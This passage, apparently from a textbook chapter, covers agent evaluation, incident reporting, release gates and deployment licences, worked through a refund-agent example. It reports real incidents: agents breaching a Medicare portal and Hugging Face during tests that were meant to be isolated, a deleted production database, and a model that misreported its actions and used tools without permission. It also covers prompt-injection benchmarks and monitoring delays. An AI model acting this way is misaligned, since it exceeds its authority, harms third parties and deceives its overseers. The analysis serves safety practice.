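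The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed made it worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16%. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the change.

A fault at the original rate would be very hard to detect in the refund canary. Suppose it affected 0.8% of cases and cut the agent's success rate on them from 90% to 45%. The overall success rate would fall by 0.36 percentage points, and at 200 cases a day the shop would need about seven months to have an 80% chance of detecting the fault. At full release, the fault would cause 72 extra failures a day.

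Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it decided to run quality checks continuously in production. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user reports.

The accounts from 2025 concern models and serving systems, so the failures affected ordinary chat as well as agents. A later account deals with an agent product. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in the harness of its coding agent:

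- On 4 March, it lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Users preferred better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A fault deleted it on every later turn as well, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but a broader set later included one evaluation with a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

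The deletion fault had passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. User reports again pointed to the problem. Anthropic said that for any change that might make the agent less capable, it would add broader evaluations, gradual releases and "soak periods", in which the change runs for a while before wider release. A soak period has to be long enough to include the conditions that trigger a fault. For the refund agent, that means waiting for customers who take two days to reply.

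## What incident reports show and how they change the tests

Users' complaints exposed faults at Anthropic that the company's own tests had missed. The refund shop will also learn of failures from customers, clerks and banks, and from checks on its own payment records. Engineers can use these reports to find out how the agent fails and write tests for those failures. They can't work out how often it fails from the reports alone, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported.

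### What a usable report contains

Engineers can do little with a message such as "my refund was wrong". Suppose a clerk compares last week's payments with the orders and finds that a customer received a €76 refund for a €38 kettle. A usable report of this incident has seven fields.

| Field | Entry for the double refund | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System version | The dated model, and the versions of the prompt, refund tool and retry rule | Engineers can run the same agent again. |
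| Permissions | Refunds of up to €500 without approval | The shop can judge how much worse the outcome could have been. |
| Trajectory | Every message, tool call and result, with times | Engineers can find the step at which the case went wrong. |
| Harm | The shop lost €38, and the customer lost nothing | Staff can rank incidents and separate them from near misses. |
| Detection | A clerk found it six days later, and the customer never complained | The shop learns how long similar incidents can stay hidden. |
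| Exposure | 140,000 cases that week, 100 of them with a payment timeout | Engineers can turn a count into a rate. |
| Cause | The payment went through, the confirmation came late, and the refund tool accepted a repeated call | Engineers know what to repair. |

The exposure used to calculate an incident rate should match the cause of the incidents. If the clerk finds 30 double refunds in the week, the rate is one in about 4,700 cases, or 30 in 100 timeouts. The rate per timeout is more useful for planning. If the payment system slows down before Christmas and times out 1,000 times a week, the shop should expect about 300 double refunds, even if the number of cases stays the same.

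An incident can also have several causes. Here the harness repeated a call whose result it didn't know, the tool accepted the repeated call, and no program compared the total refund with the price. The shop could have prevented the loss by changing any one of these. If the report lists only the slow payment system as the cause, the engineers may wait for the payment company to fix a problem they could have fixed themselves.

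### One incident and twelve reports

A verified incident proves that a failure can happen. In an earlier example, the engineers were 90% confident that a block on double refunds worked, and 500 clean runs raised their confidence only to about 94%. One verified double refund with the block in place would show that it doesn't always work. Someone has to verify each report, though, because a customer may mistake two separate refunds on a bank statement for one refund paid twice.

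A count of reports doesn't give a rate. Let R be the number of reports, N the number of runs, and q the probability that someone reports an incident. Then

estimated incident rate = R / (q × N)

Suppose there are 12 public reports of wrong payments by a widely used agent. Outsiders guess that people report 1% to 10% of such incidents, and that the agent has completed 1 million to 10 million runs.

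| | 1 million runs | 10 million runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People report 10% of incidents | 120 per million runs | 12 per million runs |
| People report 1% of incidents | 1,200 per million runs | 120 per million runs |

The highest estimate is a hundred times the lowest. At the shop's volume, the agent could make anywhere from one wrong payment every four days to 24 a day. Chance adds uncertainty too, since a count of 12 reports could plausibly come from an average of anywhere from about 6 to 21. Waiting for more reports would reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not the hundredfold range.

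Report counts can also mislead about which failure is more common. Suppose that in one month the agent refunds 100 customers twice and fails to refund ten others. If 2% of the overpaid customers and 80% of the unpaid ones complain, the shop receives two reports of double refunds and eight of missing ones, so the rarer failure looks four times as common.

The shop can avoid this problem by auditing its own records. Suppose customers reported 12 double refunds last month, and clerks check a random fifth of that month's refunds and find 40 double refunds. The total is probably about 200, with a plausible range of 150 to 260, so customers reported only about 6% of them. The shop handled 600,000 cases that month, so about one case in 3,000 led to a double refund.

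Outsiders can't audit most agents this way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that researchers often don't agree on how to measure even a single agent's failure rate.

A company can also search its logs for failures that nobody reported. OpenAI used AI judges to examine conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of its published rules for model behaviour, and users apparently couldn't perceive some of the problems. But a search based on mood would miss failures that don't upset the user, probably including the case of the woman with €76.

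### The Agent Incident Registry

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 publicly disclosed failures and weaknesses involving AI agents, covering 2022 to 5 September 2026. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that could affect which events they include and how they label them.

They built the catalogue in three steps.

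1. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press articles and court records, and found 602 candidates.
2. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Every record needed a source they could open and an exact quotation that supported it.
3. For their main analysis, they kept records that involved generative AI and in which the agent itself acted. They left out cases where, for example, a person acted on a model's bad advice. This left 336 primary records.

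Kumar and colleagues then labelled each record by how the event became public, what the agent did, how independently it acted and whether anyone suffered actual harm. In July 2025, a coding agent at the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, which they count as actual harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues count this as a demonstration because they found no record of a harmed customer.

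One person decided the labels and a second checked all of them. The check may have caught mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently, because the second reviewer could see the existing labels.

Of the 336 primary records, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. The figures below, added up from the detailed counts in the paper, show why 24% is not the chance that an agent failure hurts someone.

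| How the event became public | Primary records | With actual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 |
| An agent failed without an attacker | 38 | 34 |
| Someone disclosed a weakness in a product responsibly | 164 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack or failure | 78 | 1 |

Harm occurred in 83% of the attacks and accidents but in only about 1% of the disclosures and demonstrations. The overall share of records with actual harm, 24%, therefore depends mainly on how much researchers publish. If they published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 19%, although agents would be no safer. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with actual harm, and without that site the share rises to 31%.

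The same problem affects the comparison of more and less independent agents. Actual harm appears in 8% of primary records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but the two groups of records became public in different ways. Most of the records about assistants are disclosures of weaknesses, while more than half of those about autonomous agents are attacks or accidents. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of record types, and got 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. Autonomy may still increase harm, but we can't tell from these records whether it does.

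The records also lack much of what a usable report needs. The agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487 records. In 390 of them, the sources don't show how any safeguards performed. No record includes the number of runs in which the failure could have happened.

### Failures without an attacker

The registry is more useful for finding what a benchmark leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that combines 17 tools with 62 attacks. In every case, an attacker has hidden an instruction in the text that a tool returns, and the benchmark measures whether the agent follows it.

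The full registry has 92 records of failures without an attacker, 87 of which involved actual harm. Agents ran destructive commands or published things that nobody had asked them to. InjecAgent has no cases without an attacker, and its tasks correspond to only three of the registry's twelve kinds of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

The figure of 92 overstates the gap for language-model agents, because the paper's counts imply that 44 of these records concern physical machines without generative AI. The primary records still contain 38 failures without an attacker, 34 of which caused harm, so a test made up only of attacks is incomplete.

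InjecAgent is designed to test one kind of attack and omits accidents, so a good score on it is not evidence of general safety. The refund suite omits attacks, since its simulated customers all tell the truth and never try to manipulate the agent. To cover accidents, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the stored data, the agent's permissions and its chances to recover from errors. For the shop, that would mean testing a day with triple the usual cases, an order record that changes during the conversation, or a refund tool that loses its connection halfway through a case.

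### Near misses in public and in confidence

Near misses rarely appear in the public record. Of the 92 failures in the full registry that involved no attacker, only five harmed nobody. Near misses are probably more common than this suggests, because when a safeguard stops a bad action, the company usually has nothing to explain and no reason to publish.

In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can voluntarily report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, even when no harm resulted. NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. NASA doesn't regulate aviation, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A pilot can therefore explain that she misread an instruction because she was tired, a detail she might leave out of a public statement.

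Entries in the Agent Incident Registry are easier for outsiders to check than confidential reports because each has a public source. Neither kind of collection gives an incident rate. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns its own reports can't show the total frequency of incidents or a stable trend.

The shop could run a small version of the aviation system. A clerk who stops a second refund would fill in a short form, which nobody would use to judge her work. Australia's planned reporting rules may give AI companies a similar incentive. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report promptly.

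### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, during an internal test, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given it a research task about medical spending. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

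The slow reporting drew most of the criticism. In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the dates from these messages.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gained access to the portal. | 0 |
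| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after a review of past runs. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems. | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email in a daily check. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. | 88 |
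| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident. | 92 |

OpenAI said it took 29 days to get from its own record to the email because it was checking the facts. The agency took the portal offline five days after the email, so an earlier email would probably have shortened the exposure by weeks. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted that it is better to warn people even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

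Early reports do contain mistakes, which is the main argument for waiting. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that in September officials named three other websites the agents might have affected, then said activity there appeared normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, at five or more Australian government websites. A reporting system can handle such changes if each version of a report has a date and separates confirmed facts from suspicions.

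OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations about incidents. These figures don't give a meaningful incident rate, because one organisation may have had several incidents, the review was still under way, and many of the runs may have had no way of reaching an outside system.

The government's rapid review produced 18 recommendations in November, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the review's findings remain unpublished. Most public information about the agent's behaviour therefore still comes from OpenAI.

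### When companies choose what to disclose

On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents had written to outside websites. Independent researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Eleven days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. The Medicare incident became public the following week. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would show a sharp rise in September 2026 because OpenAI had started to look harder and publish more, even though the agents had done these things earlier. A regulator shouldn't rank companies by their number of reports, because the company that searches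 its logs most carefully would look the most dangerous.

### A test that harmed a real company

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI security test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes this as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. OpenAI ran the test in what it believed was an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities.

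The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained access to private repositories and login credentials, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said at a conference in November that the agents had stolen no critical information. Other organisations were also affected, and ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported at the end of July that there were more of them than OpenAI had first announced.

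According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. The agents continued on OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity and the company began to shut them down. The victim noticed this incident first, whereas only the developer noticed the Medicare one. An incident system that relies only on victims or only on developers would have received one of these reports late or not at all.

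The evidence is better than for the Medicare incident because two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating independently and without payment.

The design of the test appears to have contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, an opinion article, lists conditions that make this kind of cheating more likely: a task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have broad tools, and harm to others doesn't affect the score. Benchmark designers can only score what they think of, and few would think to subtract points for damage to another company. The agents' efforts did not raise their score in this case.

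The incident doesn't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. OpenAI argues that its production safeguards would have recognised the activity as unsafe. That is plausible, but it is the company's own judgement about a situation that didn't occur. The agent in the Medicare incident also ran without the usual safeguards of a public model.

It does show that running a benchmark can cause harm. A test is free of risk to customers only if the agent can't reach a live system. In a comparable case at Anthropic, a Claude Mythos 5 agent under evaluation published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The refund shop should confirm that its test environment has no working connection to the payment system or to real customers' addresses, and it should monitor test runs as closely as live ones.

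OpenAI's report also lists two earlier events. In May, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways through an internal system, and in early July they caused an outage of that system. Whatever OpenAI knew about these events at the time, a good internal reporting system should bring such near misses to someone's attention.

### From an incident to a test

Suppose a customer reports that she asked the refund agent for €38 for her broken kettle and it sent her €45 for her working toaster. The shop could respond in eight steps.

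1. **Contain.** The shop sends refunds on orders with several items to its staff, and looks for other customers with the same problem. It can do this before anyone knows the cause.
2. **Preserve the trajectory.** Engineers save every message, tool call and result, together with the version numbers and the order record as it stood. They do this early because the provider may soon replace the model behind the name they use.
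3. **Reproduce.** They replay the case 100 times, and the agent picks the toaster in six. If the mistake never recurred, it could still be a rare one, or the replay could lack something that was present in the live system.
4. **Find the causes.** They change one thing at a time. When they list the kettle before the toaster in the order record, another 100 replays produce no mistake. If the order of the items made no difference, that would happen only about 0.2% of the time.
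5. **Add a test for the class of failure.** They write 60 tasks in which a customer wants a refund for one of several items, with different products, prices and wording.
6. **Restrict or repair.** As a restriction, staff could keep handling all orders with several items. As a repair, the harness could show the customer the name and price of the chosen item, and block the refund until she confirms both.
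7. **Rerun the full suite.** The repair adds a question to many conversations. Some customers may give up, or the agent may start asking for confirmation twice.
8. **Monitor.** The new version goes through a canary release, and clerks regularly compare a sample of refunds with what the customers asked for.

Step 4 may need preparation. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, safety restrictions on its usual closed model prevented it from processing the attackers' methods. The company tried several models and settled on an open one that it could adapt, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of Wolf's talk. A company that plans to analyse incidents with a language model should check beforehand whether the model will process the logs.

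OpenAI has used part of this procedure. IT Brief UK reports that the company replayed a small set of internal environments in which a model had taken unwanted actions, and that the new controls caught far more of those actions. OpenAI also found that the model retained instructions less reliably during long tasks, and changed its training in response.

### How many clean replays a repair needs

Before the repair, the agent picked the toaster in 6% of replays. If the repair did nothing, the chance of *n* clean replays in a row would be 0.94^n. This is 5.1% for 48 replays and 4.8% for 49, so the engineers need 49 clean replays to reject an unchanged rate of 6% at the 95% level.

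That result would be much stronger evidence against a useless repair than against an incomplete one. If the repair had only halved the failure rate to 3%, there would still be a 22% chance that all 49 replays would be clean.

The 6% is also uncertain, because it comes from six failures in 100 replays. The true rate before the repair could plausibly have been as low as 2.2%, in which case the engineers would need 135 clean replays. They can reduce this uncertainty by running more replays before they repair the agent.

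A passing result is weaker evidence when engineers have tried many repairs, just as it is when they have checked a canary release many times. If they try ten useless repairs with 49 replays each, the chance that at least one passes is 39%. Engineers should therefore test a repair that passes after many failed attempts on a second set of replays that they didn't use to choose it.

Engineers can test a fix for the double refund in only a few runs, because delaying the confirmation on purpose makes the faulty tool pay twice every time.

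### Repairs that fit only the last incident

Replays of the kettle case can't show whether the agent now handles other orders correctly. If an engineer added "Make sure you refund the kettle and not the toaster" to the prompt, the agent might pass all 49 replays and still confuse a blender with a mixer. This is overfitting, in which a change works on the examples used to develop it but fails on similar ones.

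The shop can detect a repair that is too narrow by holding back some of the new tasks. The engineers receive 40 of the 60 variants, and a colleague keeps the other 20 until the repair is finished. If the new version passes all 40 visible tasks but fails five of the hidden ones, the repair is too narrow. The engineers will want to study those five failures, and after that the tasks are no longer hidden, so the colleague has to write new ones.

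The hidden tasks should differ in ways related to the cause of the incident. Twenty tasks that only replace "kettle" with another product would mostly repeat the same test. Better variants would include two identical items at different prices, a customer who names the wrong product, or an order from which the customer has already returned one item. Even then, 20 passes out of 20 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14% on such cases, so the shop still needs its checks on live refunds.

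In the replays that IT Brief UK describes, OpenAI tested its new controls on environments where it already knew the model had misbehaved, so the controls may do less well elsewhere. A better test would include environments that the controls' designers had never seen.

Choosing which class of failure to test also takes judgement. The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents involved different systems, but in both, an agent looking for answers during an internal test went somewhere it had no permission to go. If OpenAI tested only whether agents could repeat the July break-in, it would learn little about the June one. A broader test would put a useful answer in an imitation system that can't affect anyone, clearly deny the agent access, and record what the agent does next.

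The new tasks also change what the benchmark score means. Suppose the repaired agent still scores 94.1% on the original 500 tasks and passes 70% of the 60 difficult new ones. Its score on all 560 is 91.5%, which looks like a decline even though the agent has improved. After several incidents, past failures would make up more of the suite, and which ones were included would depend partly on which customers complained. The shop should therefore report the incident tests separately and keep the original 500 tasks to represent its ordinary work.

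## How a pre-deployment gate differs from a deployment licence

Once the repaired refund agent passes its old and new tests, the shop uses a pre-deployment gate to decide whether this version is good enough to release. A deployment licence sets what the agent may do after release and for how long.

"Licence" here means a permission that works like a licence but has no legal status. When the shop's managers allow the agent to pay refunds, no customer can enforce the terms of that permission.

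| | Pre-deployment gate | Deployment licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Is this version good enough to release? | What may the agent do now, and on what conditions? |
| Decision-maker | Someone who can block the release, such as the head of engineering | Someone who answers for the agent in operation and can stop it, such as the head of customer service |
| Evidence | Results from before the release | The same results, plus audits and incident reports as they come in |
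| Scope | One version of the agent | Named actions, amounts, users and languages |
| Duration | A single decision | Until a set date or event, when the shop must renew it |
| Changes | A new version goes through the gate again. | A listed change ends or narrows the permission, even if nobody planned a release. |
| Continuing duties | None | Monitoring, audits and incident reports |
| Grounds for withdrawal | None, because the decision is over | A broken condition, a named trigger or new evidence |

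The canary release described earlier was structured like a small licence. It was limited to 1% of cases and eight weeks, and it had rules for returning cases to the incumbent. Its results then served as the gate for wider release.

### The refund agent's gate

To pass the shop's gate, a candidate must succeed on at least 95% of the 500 tasks and commit no severe failure, such as a payment to the wrong person. The candidate that scored 94.1% in an earlier example would fail. Chance can decide the result for candidates near the threshold. If the engineers run each task once, a candidate with a true success rate of 94% has about a 20% chance of reaching the required 475 passes, and one with a true rate of 96% has about a 10% chance of missing it.

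The rule on severe failures has to be separate because an average can hide them. Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, proposes a readiness score that combines four marks out of 100: behaviour under test (E), the quality of the agent's instructions and tools (Q), evidence of compliance (C) and governance (G). With equal weights, the score is

score = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

An agent might score 98, 95 and 90 on the first three and 40 on governance, because nobody is responsible for shutting it down. Its ordinary average is 81 and its score by this formula is 76, so the high scores still hide most of the problem. Bousetouane therefore adds hard blocks, which keep the final score below the release threshold if there is a critical safety failure or mandatory evidence is missing, whatever the other scores are. Bousetouane works for a company that develops software for such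 assessments, but the argument for hard blocks depends only on the arithmetic.

Even a strict gate lets rare failures through. The severe failure in the canary example occurs once in 5,000 cases, so it has a 90% chance of not appearing in 500 independent runs. The shop can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do.

### The refund agent's licence

The licence allows the agent to pay refunds of up to €50 for requests in English and German. A clerk must approve anything larger. The licence ends when the model or the tools change, and the shop suspends it if a daily comparison of payments with orders shows six or more wrong payments.

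| Condition | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- |
| English and German only | In shadow mode, clerks reviewed hundreds of cases in each of these languages but only 40 in Dutch. |
| Refunds of up to €50 | The canary release produced 6,000 of these without a wrong payment. |
| A clerk's approval for larger refunds | The canary release produced only 150 of these, also without a wrong payment. |
| Expiry when the model or tools change | The incident report on the double refund traced the loss to the retry rule and the refund tool, so a clean record with one version says little about the next. |
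| Suspension after six wrong payments in a day | An audit showed that customers report only about 6% of double refunds, so the trigger relies on payment records instead of complaints. |

Even if the agent handled all 40 Dutch cases correctly, its error rate in Dutch could be as high as 7%. The rule of three, applied to the canary results, gives an upper bound on the rate of wrong payments of 0.05% for small refunds and 2% for large ones. The refund tool can pay up to €500, so the shop can't rule out an average loss of €10 per large refund, compared with 2.5 cents per small one. The clerks' decisions on large refunds will add to this evidence, and the shop can raise the limit later if the agent's proposals prove reliable.

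The limit has to apply to the total refunded on an order. Otherwise, the agent could refund the whole €83 order as €38 and €45, each below €50. The payment system should enforce the limit so that the agent can't ignore it. The limit won't prevent the mistaken €45 refund for the toaster, which is within the limit.

The suspension trigger has to suit the volume of cases. In the canary release, a single payment to the wrong person was enough to stop the candidate. Suppose the shop now accepts an average of two wrong payments of any kind a day. A trigger of one would suspend the agent on 86% of days, even if nothing had changed. A trigger of six would suspend it only about once every two months. If a fault then raised the average to eight a day, the trigger of six would have an 81% chance of stopping the agent on the first day.

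Someone also has to take over the agent's cases when its licence is suspended. If the licence covers 15,000 cases a day and a clerk needs three minutes for each, a suspension creates 750 hours of work a day. A shop that has retired its old agent and dismissed most of its clerks will be reluctant to suspend the licence.

### When a pass becomes open-ended permission

People often confuse a gate with a licence by treating a passed gate as permission that never expires. Suppose the refund agent passes in January. In March, a manager raises its limit to €200 because nobody has complained. In April, the shop adds French, and in June the model provider points the shop's alias at a newer model. An untested model can now pay refunds of up to €200 in French, though nobody decided that it should. The January result is still correct for the system that was tested, but the shop no longer runs that system.

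Agents can change so quickly that a gate result is out of date within weeks. Nubank's developers took 4.4 days per version while building their newer support agent. At that pace, a year-old gate result would be about 80 versions behind.

The same reasoning applies to a single approval. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026), a proposal for controlling agents' actions, treats a person's approval as a lease on one specific action. The approval expires or needs renewal if the target, policy, agent or session changes. For example, a clerk's approval to send €83 to the customer's card doesn't cover sending it to another card. Wang's company sells software of this kind, but the shop could apply the rule with a few lines of ordinary code.

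### When monitoring becomes an excuse for a weaker gate

The opposite mistake is to loosen the gate on the assumption that monitoring will catch whatever gets through. Relying on monitoring is reasonable for harm that the shop can undo, such as a wrong refund still within the one-hour hold.

Monitoring might stop the agent after its first message containing another customer's address instead of its tenth, but it can't undo that first message. To prevent it, the shop needs a stricter test before release or a filter that checks each message before it goes out.

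Monitoring times at AI developers illustrate the problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for suspending training and evaluation that involve tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But up to an hour can pass before the pause, and the harmful package that a Claude model published during an evaluation ran on 15 real systems in about that time.

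OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of a command. This shortens the last step, but someone must still notice the problem and give the command.

### OpenAI's release rules

Developers of the underlying models also set conditions for release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. These requirements are internal gates. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

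OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced that version, lists "irremediable" harm among the criteria for the risks the framework covers. That fits the argument for strict gates where correction comes too late. OpenAI also promised to reassess safeguards when new evidence emerges, which resembles a licence condition. However, it may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. At the shop, the equivalent would be to reconsider the €50 limit because a competitor's agent pays €500, even though the evidence about the shop's own agent had not changed.

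OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach it. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release. In August, it had already paused many training and evaluation jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. The pause shows how a licence works when the standard rises, because activity that qualified under the old rules has to qualify again.

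### The proposal on safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The conclusion applies only to that context, so a good safety case would list the uses its evidence covers.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea at an earlier stage. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

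1. The team responsible for a training run writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for gaps and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The first team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
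5. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, staff begin a prepared plan to pause all related runs.

The review with its vetoes is a gate, and the two kinds of pause are licence conditions. The veto is stronger than the procedure in the *Preparedness Framework*, where leaders can overrule the advisory group. The proposal would also count safety in performance reviews, which ties promotion and pay more closely to it. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi would extend the veto to board members and ordinary technical staff.

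thezvi also wants a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This would make a better suspension trigger, because near misses can reveal a fault before anyone suffers harm.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposal covered only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, goes further by requiring a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, from research through internal use to release. However, it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

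### Who can enforce the rules

| Provision | Function | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No release at the High level without adequate safeguards | Gate | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight from a board committee |
| Veto over a training run | Gate | Any of the senior reviewers |
| Pause after an unanswered alert | Licence condition | OpenAI's monitoring software and staff |
| Regular reassessment of reports on released models | Licence condition | Public authorities, to the extent that the law gives them the power |

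The last row is the clearest case where outsiders may have some power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out practices that the company links to Californian and EU law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. These duties continue after release, as they would under a licence.

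Outside experts now see more of the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will examine the company's models and safeguards from inside: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Publishing findings can put pressure on a company, but the right to publish is weaker than a veto. The assessors also get less access than OpenAI's own employees, although chief executive Sam Altman pledged employee-level access in September.

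Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. By 1 December, OpenAI had also proposed shared capability thresholds, which each company's models could cross only after the company had demonstrated adequate safeguards. That would be a gate for every developer, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce it and what role governments would have.

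Measurement is another difficulty. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

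The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite the older framework too, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The common elements include conditions for halting development, which are gates, and evaluations after deployment, which a licence would also need. The comparison is not recent, and companies revise their own policies, so it can't establish what Anthropic's current version requires. The power to revise also limits enforcement, since a company can remove a condition before it has to obey it.

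### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped a release at the pre-deployment gate in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas: it was more deceptive about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

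Both faults would also undermine a licence. An agent that exceeds its authority will test every limit set only by its instructions, and one that misreports its actions can't be monitored through its messages.

Jain compared the candidate with its predecessor. As with the Airbnb release, a fixed pass mark might not have stopped the candidate. A gate can include both a comparison with the predecessor and a fixed pass mark.

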